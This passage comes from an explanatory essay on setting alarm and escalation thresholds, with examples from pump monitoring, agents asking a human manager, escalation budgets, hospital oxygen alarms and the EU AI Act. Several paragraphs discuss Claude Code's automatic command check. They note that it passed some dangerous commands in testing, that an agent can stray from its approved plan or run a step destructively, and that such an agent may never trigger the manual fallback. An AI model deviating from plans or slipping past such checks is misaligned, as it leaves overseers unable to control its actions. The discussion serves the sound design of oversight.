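expected cost of escalating = cost of the call + P(answer in time) × person's expected cost + P(no answer in time) × expected cost of the default.

If the operator answers only 32% of calls in time and the pump otherwise keeps running, escalating a 0.5% chance of a leak leads to an average loss of 0.28 units, compared with 0.25 for leaving the pump alone. A longer queue can therefore make it better for the system to decide a case itself, even when the operator's skill hasn't changed.

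To learn such a rule, developers need past cases with both the right answer and the person's answer. They can then train one model to predict the person's errors, or train the machine and the deferral rule together, so that the machine improves most on the cases it will keep. But if operators have only seen escalated pumps, the plant has no record of how they would judge the rest. Their error rate may also change when they handle 425 calls a day instead of 100, so a rule that sends them more work can make its own error estimates wrong.

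Developers can often test a rule on saved records if the person reviews only finished work. Chatrath and colleagues note that this isn't possible when the person steps in partway through a task. The intervention changes what happens next, so developers have to run the rule or simulate it.

In Anthropic's study, the automatic check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers saw those commands among routine prompts, with no warning about them. A person who received only a few doubtful commands, with the reason for the doubt, might catch many more of the dangerous ones.

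### Several agents and one person

So far, each case has been judged separately, but while a person answers one question, other questions have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem for a manager who supervises several AI agents, each lacking one piece of information. An agent buying supplies, for instance, may not know the longest delivery time that the manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask the manager. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. The aim is to minimize the total loss from delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

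A single agent with nothing else to do should ask a person after a certain number of failed searches, which depends on the penalty for interrupting. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is up to 1.5 units, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching takes time away from that work. In another example, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer themselves can also lead them to ask more often, while still reducing the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that organizations shouldn't judge agents solely by how rarely they ask.

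The order of the answers matters too. Suppose A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. C has a delay cost of 0.5 and needs the person. The manager is always available, and the table shows the expected total cost of answering each one first.

| First answer goes to | Only A and B waiting | A, B and C waiting |
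|---|---|---|
| A | 6.10 | 7.65 |
| B | 6.14 | 7.36 |
| C | – | 7.86 |

When only A and B need help, the manager should help A, the urgent one. When C joins, the manager should help B first and let A search, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no priority score based on each task alone can be right in both situations.

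An exact solution takes too long to compute when there are many tasks. The proposed shortcut solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, then adds each pair's extra penalty from sharing the person. If two agents can only wait for an answer, that extra penalty is the smaller of their two delay penalties, divided by the chance that the person is available. With delay penalties of 4 and 1 and a 50% chance, it is 2. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the shortcut's average penalty was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average penalty in a trial with real language models.

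The model leaves out the problems that dominate the pump example. It assumes that the person always answers correctly and doesn't tire, and that losses from delay rise steadily instead of jumping after ten minutes. Whom the person answers first matters less in the three-agent example than the table might suggest, since the loss from starting with A is only about 4% higher than from starting with B.

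Real systems already adjust escalation to the staff available. OpenTable can change the thresholds in its customer-service agents' rules when staffing is tight, according to a source that Wang and colleagues cite.

A designer can build such a limit in from the start by setting a budget for escalations. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, do this for a small AI model that operates a computer and hands difficult tasks to a stronger model. They rank past tasks by the small model's uncertainty and set the threshold so that the desired share of tasks lies above it. If the system can escalate both at the start of a task and later on, the second threshold should escalate

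(total budget − share escalated at the start) ÷ (1 − share escalated at the start)

of the remaining tasks. With a total budget of 40% and 20% escalated at the start, that is 25%.

The method sets the second threshold using the highest score from each past run, because one high score is enough to escalate a run. If steps were independent, a threshold that only 5% of individual steps exceed would escalate about 64% of 20-step runs. At matched escalation rates, the method completed 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks than escalating at random. The escalated tasks went to a stronger model, which doesn't get tired or have a backlog, so the result supports the method's choice of tasks but can't show how well human review would work.

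A budget needs only a ranking of cases, so it works even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate. But a threshold based on ordinary days won't keep escalations within the budget during a blackout, when far more cases than usual score above it. The threshold then has to rise as the queue grows, and more cases will get the default action.

### Defaults, larger decisions and fallbacks

For the pumps, a good default matters more than a faster operator might expect. The table shows the daily cost with one operator, 425 calls and three minutes per check. In the second column, the operator skips any call that has already waited ten minutes.

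| If no answer comes within ten minutes | Every call in order | Expired calls skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Pump keeps running | 379 | 220 |
| System stops pumps with a fault probability above 2% | 206 | 140 |

Skipping expired calls raises the share answered in time from 32% to 68%, because the operator no longer spends time on pumps that can't be saved. The system can also apply the default immediately when a new call has three ahead of it, since the new call would take about 12 minutes to clear.

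In the blackout, Waymo's cars also defaulted to staying where they were until an answer came. This keeps a car from crossing when it shouldn't, but the stopped car can block an ambulance. Smith says that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as fully able to drive without a person. Designers should therefore judge a waiting machine by how it affects everyone around it, including when hundreds of other machines are waiting too.

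Another remedy is to give people fewer, larger decisions. After the blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a whole region as without power, so that its cars send fewer requests about individual signals. One decision about a district can replace hundreds about intersections, and a person has time to make it properly, but a mistake would affect every car in the area. Waymo also added an alert for sudden surges in requests, which should let staff step in before the queue gets long.

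For coding agents, the equivalent is to have the user approve a plan and let software check the commands. The check is still needed because an agent can depart from its plan or carry out a harmless-sounding step in a destructive way. Anthropic also doesn't prompt users about some decisions. Its check is designed never to approve sending private code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which is consistent with the study of testers if these reviews are rare enough that people take them seriously.

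A fallback brings in a person when the automatic process seems to be going wrong. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. After any other block, the agent is left to find another way. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, and asking the user about each block would have interrupted all of those sessions.

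These limits are high enough that isolated mistakes will rarely trigger them. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would be wrongly blocked about twenty times in 5,000 harmless checked actions. Three wrongful blocks in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but an agent may try several versions of the same harmless command and have each one blocked. A person can usually resolve this kind of misunderstanding quickly.

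Returning to manual approval brings back the kind of prompt that most testers approved without noticing the danger. A single message explaining what the agent tried, why the check blocked it and what the choices are would help the user make a better decision. The counter also rises only when the check blocks something, so an agent whose dangerous commands all get through will never trigger the fallback.

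## Setting and revising thresholds in a working system

Before the pump system shuts down its first pump, the plant has to settle the costs, the base rate, the operator's workload and the default action. Some of these figures will be guesses, and any of them can change later. A practical procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the costs of each error and who set them.
2. Estimate the base rate where the system will run.
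3. Run the system silently before it may act.
4. Count the alarms that each threshold would produce, and compare them with what the staff can handle.
5. Choose a threshold for each action.
6. Monitor the results and revise the settings.

The people who decide how much weight to give each type of error should include someone who bears its consequences, such as a maintenance worker for missed faults and a production manager for needless shutdowns. If the plant records their names and reasons, later staff can tell when a weight is out of date.

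The base rate has to be measured at the plant itself, because a supplier's figure comes from other plants. In a month, the plant would record about 300 faults, enough to estimate the rate to within about 11%. A smaller plant with one fault a day would record only about 30, which gives a margin of about 36%. Even that error would move the score threshold by no more than about 0.15, so a month is long enough for either plant.

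### The silent run

In a silent run, the system scores every case but takes no action, and the plant's existing protections stay in place. This is the best chance to measure the system's hit rate, because it can't yet affect the pumps. Estimating the hit rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 faults, which would take eight days to collect at the pump plant and more than eleven weeks at the smaller plant.

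Old recordings can supply some of the same information sooner. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) replayed the blood oxygen readings of 962 patients under four alarm limits and eleven delays. An alarm set to sound after 25 seconds below 88% would have gone off 62% less often than one set to sound after 15 seconds below 90%. At the stricter setting, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate, with a median of 4.6 alarms an hour each. A unit that staffs for the average patient will overload the nurses caring for these patients.

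The same kind of count can help at home, where parents respond to the alarms. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* covers 20 babies with lung disease who had oxygen monitors at home. One hospital's usual settings would have caused a median of 23 alarms every eight hours. An oxygen saturation limit of 80% with a 15-second delay would have caused less than one.

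These counts can't show which alarms mattered. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that a slightly lower oxygen limit and ten more seconds of delay could remove up to 55% of low-oxygen alarms, but warns that the data can't show which patients would have got worse. An alarm that stopped quickly may have been harmless, or it may have stopped because a nurse turned up the oxygen.

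McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, could not tell from months of monitor logs whether alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them had needed intervention, so three of them watched the staff for an hour. Of the 131 oxygen alarms that stopped this way, 128 had needed no intervention, though an hour is a short sample.

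### Settings for the pumps

The table shows what the plant might write down if one operator can take 100 calls a day.

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Miss 50, false shutdown 1, call 0.1 | Agreed by managers and maintenance staff |
| Base rate | 10 faults in 10,000 checks | One month's count |
| Call the operator | Score above 2.34 (probability 1.2%) | Produces about 100 calls a day |
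| Shut down without asking | Score above 3.65 (probability 39%) | Operator's time is better spent on other pumps |
| No answer within ten minutes | Shut down if probability is above 2% | Best rule without an operator |
| Review | Monthly, or after any day with over 130 calls | Three standard deviations above normal |

The limit of 130 calls would reveal only some changes. If worn bearings raised the scores of all healthy pumps by 0.5, calls would jump to about 325 a day, and plant staff would notice immediately. If the number of faults doubled, calls would rise only from about 100 to 105, which is well within normal daily variation. Staff therefore also have to count confirmed faults, including breakdowns that the system missed.

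### Hospitals that changed their alarm limits

Several hospitals have revised their alarm thresholds and carefully counted the alarms that resulted, but most had only weak ways of finding out whether an emergency went undetected under the new settings.

Boston Medical Center changed its default heart rate and rhythm alarms on one cardiology floor in a six-week pilot. *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (Medical Xpress, 2014) reports that audible alarms fell from 87,823 to 9,967 a week. The hospital then extended the new defaults to all 310 of its beds with remote heart monitoring, and alarms from these monitors fell by 60%, according to ECRI, a US organization that studies the safety of medical technology. There was no control group, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

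The safety evidence is much weaker. The hospital told ECRI that these units had had no incident reports or emergency resuscitation calls since the pilot. That would be extraordinary for ten units of monitored patients, so the hospital may have meant only events linked to alarms. Incident reports are also a poor way to find missed events, because staff can't report a problem they never noticed.

*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) compared two neuroscience intensive care units in San Francisco. One unit lowered its low-oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds, while the other served as the control. Oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 per patient per hour in the first unit and rose from 0.81 to 0.90 in the control unit. Mammone describes the study as a randomized trial, but each setting applied to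 a whole unit, so other differences between the units could have contributed to the result. Because the limit and the delay changed together, the study also can't separate their effects.

The nurses may hardly have noticed the change, because oxygen alarms were a small share of the alarms they heard. Audible alarms of all kinds fell only from 6.7 to 6.3 an hour, which did not differ significantly from the change in the control unit. Mammone also looked for harm by counting cardiopulmonary arrests and acute breathing emergencies for six months before and after the change. They fell from six to three in the unit with the new settings and from three to one in the control unit. These counts are reassuring but far too small to rule out a modest increase in risk.

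McCauley and colleagues came closer to testing a longer delay by itself. Their unit at the Mayo Clinic first widened the oxygen limits from 90–95% to 88–97%, and the targeted alarms fell from 14 to 10 per infant per hour. Later, with the same limits and the same type of sensor, the unit doubled the delay for low readings to 20 seconds, and the rate was 6. But each stage covered only 30 patient-days, and the rate rose to 8 when the unit added a new sensor in the next stage, so part of the earlier fall could have been chance. Infants spent about half their time in the target oxygen range both before and after the program. This measure is a useful check on routine care, but it could miss a few brief, dangerous drops.

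A better check is to measure harm without relying on the alarms. *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control* (Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska, 2019) compared tight and loose alarm settings in 21 infants in Warsaw whose ventilators adjusted their oxygen automatically. Each infant switched between the two settings daily, with the first chosen at random. The loose settings had limits about two points wider and a delay of 90 seconds instead of 30. The median alarm rate was 5.2 an hour with the tight settings and 1.6 with the loose ones.

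A separate recorder logged oxygen levels every five seconds, so the researchers could see dangerous periods that set off no alarm. The infants spent a median of 0.2% of the time below 80% oxygen with the loose settings and 0.3% with the tight ones. However, 11 of the 14 episodes of excess oxygen that lasted at least three minutes occurred with the loose settings, a result that deserves a larger study. The trial also can't show that a 90-second delay is safe where nurses adjust the oxygen by hand, because the ventilator was correcting most problems during the delay.

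It is also unclear how long such improvements last. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence on lasting improvement or on how well staff monitored patients.

### Who should adjust the threshold

People who work with a system know things that its designers don't, so it seems sensible to let them adjust it. In a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, people who set their own alert thresholds did nearly as well as people whose system always chose the best one. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, reports that they moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. They may still have done well because small mistakes near the best threshold do little harm, as with the pumps, but a manager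 can't count on the mistakes being small.

Botzer and colleagues ran an experiment with 72 engineering students, who set the threshold for a light that marked products as faulty. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty, and students lost 50 points for one kind of error and 120 for the other. One group saw the predictive values that each threshold would produce, another saw the hit and false alarm rates, and the third saw neither. The first group lost an average of 8.7 points per product, the second 9.9 and the third 11.8, though only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

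The group that saw predictive values adjusted well to the base rate but largely ignored the costs. Across all groups, participants adjusted to the costs less than a third as much as they should have. An adjustable system should therefore show the predictive value at each setting and do the cost calculation itself.

*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes two intensive care units in an Israeli hospital that trained nurses to set alarm limits, which had been the doctors' job. Observers recorded alarms and responses before and after the change, with no control group. The change was not meant to reduce alarms. Audible alarms per half-hour session fell from about 23 to 11 in the adult unit but rose from 13 to 20 in the children's unit. The researchers did not collect patient outcomes, so the study can't show whether the nurses' limits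 hid any emergencies.

The share of monitor alarms that got any response rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit, which could easily be chance, and fell from 64% to 45% in the adult unit. (The study's abstract says the adult unit's rate stayed at 50%, which contradicts its table.) The adult nurses may have become more selective, but the share of the adult unit's staff who said that repeated alarms made them indifferent also rose, from 14% of the 21 people surveyed before to 43% of the 14 surveyed after. Most nurses who took the training felt confident about setting limits, but that doesn't show that they set them well.

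Adjusting alarm limits for individual patients often achieves little. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (2017) found no significant change in heart rate alarms after staff first adjusted a patient's limits. In one case, someone lowered the limit from 50 to 48 beats per minute, and 41 more alarms followed in under three hours because the patient's heart rate kept falling just below 48. Half the patients stayed on the hospital's defaults throughout.

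In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2018), Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues tried software that suggests a new limit when a nurse keeps silencing the same alarm. Heart rate alarms fell by 9%, but total alarms fell by only 2.8%. The researchers reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarms.

The best arrangement is probably a carefully chosen default that staff can adjust within limits. At Boston Medical Center, a nurse can change a setting without waiting for a doctor if a second nurse agrees. Nurses in Mammone's units cleared individual changes when they reset the monitors at the start of a shift, so a limit meant for one bad night could not stay in force for weeks. The pump operator could likewise move a threshold for a day, while a permanent change would go back to the people who agreed on the costs.

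### Why operating data mislead

Once a system starts acting, its records become a poor guide to whether the threshold is right. If the system stops a pump and a crew replaces a worn bearing, nobody learns whether the bearing would have failed. A command that a filter blocks never runs, so its effects remain unknown. When a score falls below the threshold, the plant learns about a missed fault only if the pump breaks down and someone connects the breakdown to that score.

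These gaps can distort the next threshold. With automatic shutdown at 2.50, inspections would confirm 6.9 faults a day. A manager who treated that as the base rate would raise the threshold to 2.62. Inspections would then confirm fewer faults, which would seem to justify another increase. For the pumps, the threshold stops rising at about 2.65, and the daily cost increases only from 216 to 222. The threshold would rise further with a detector that misses most events.

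Overrides also mislead because they record a person's opinion. Of 100 calls a day, about 4.9 involve a faulty pump. If the operator recognizes 60% of these and marks the rest as false alarms, the log will list about two faulty pumps a day as healthy. Retraining the system on that log would teach it to overlook the same faults as the operator, making the operator less useful as a second check. At the Alabama hospital where doctors overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, a system trained on their choices would learn to give almost no alerts.

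### Audits and planted cases

Random audits can fill part of this gap. An engineer inspects some pumps that scored below the threshold. With a single threshold at 2.50, about 9,930 cases a day fall below it, and 3.1 of them are faults. At that rate, 100 purely random inspections a day would find about one fault a month.

Inspecting mostly near the threshold is more efficient. About 608 cases a day score between 1.50 and 2.50, and they include 2.4 of the 3.1 missed faults. If 80 of the 100 inspections came from this range, the engineers would find a fault about every three days. They would count each one as 7.6 faults, since they inspect one in 7.6 of these cases. The other 20 inspections would rarely find anything, but they could reveal a fault that doesn't affect the score, such as one hidden by a dead sensor.

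Planted cases test the operator as well. The plant can replay readings from a past fault as if they came from a pump that is running now, and see whether the operator recognizes the problem. The software has to block any real shutdown during the test. Two planted faults a day would give 80 in 40 days, enough to measure the operator's recognition rate to within about ten percentage points. The right answer is known without relying on anyone's judgment, which is why Anthropic's study of permission prompts also used planted commands. But people who expect tests may pay more attention than usual, and replaying old faults doesn't test how the operator would handle a new kind.

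Neither method shows what would have happened without the action. An organization can learn this only by varying the action at random, as the MADIT-RIT trial did by assigning patients to different defibrillator settings. This is acceptable only when nobody has good reason to think one of the settings is worse.

### One threshold for different groups

Suppose two sites each have half the pumps, and nine of the ten daily faults occur at site A. Both sites use a threshold of 2.50.

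| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per day | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Real faults | 9 | 1 |
| Faults caught | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| False shutdowns | 31 | 31 |
| False shutdowns for each fault caught | 5 | 45 |
| Daily saving compared with no system | 280 | 3.5 |

The system has the same hit rate and false alarm rate at both sites, so by those measures it treats them equally. But site B has just as many needless shutdowns as site A and gets almost no benefit in return. Its staff would also have much better reason to start ignoring the system.

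With separate thresholds of 2.30 for site A and 3.04 for site B, the total daily cost would fall from 216 to 194. False shutdowns at site B would drop to 6 a day, but the system would catch only 49% of the faults there, compared with 76% at site A. If a failing pump can injure someone, workers at site B could reasonably object that a fault near them is less likely to set off a shutdown.

If two groups have different base rates, no choice of thresholds removes every difference between them. Their alarms can be equally reliable only if the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate differs between the groups.

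The problem is more serious when the cases are people. Separate thresholds like these would give 53 false alarms a day at site A and 6 at site B, so a harmless case at site A would be almost nine times as likely to set one off. That is good engineering for pumps, but if the sites were two ethnic groups and the alarms were fraud investigations, innocent people in one group would come under suspicion far more often, which could be illegal in many places.

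Groups can also differ in their scores. Botzer and colleagues point out that younger children normally have faster heartbeats, so a single heart rate limit for all ages may cause too many alarms for some of them. An average over the whole ward would hide this, so a designer should check the two error rates and the predictive value for each group.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

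These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to December 2, 2027. The remaining high-risk duties, which cover AI in products such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. The oversight requirements did not change, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mainly provided more time.

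Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it operates, but it sets no threshold, response time or staffing level. If the pumps supplied drinking water, the shutdown system could well count as high-risk. A plant that gave one operator a stop button and 425 calls a day would have a person formally in charge, but that person would clear only about a third of the calls in time. Whether this counts as effective oversight is untested, since the duty is not yet in force. The plant would have a much stronger case with a workload the operator can handle, a safe default for unanswered calls, and results from tests with planted faults.
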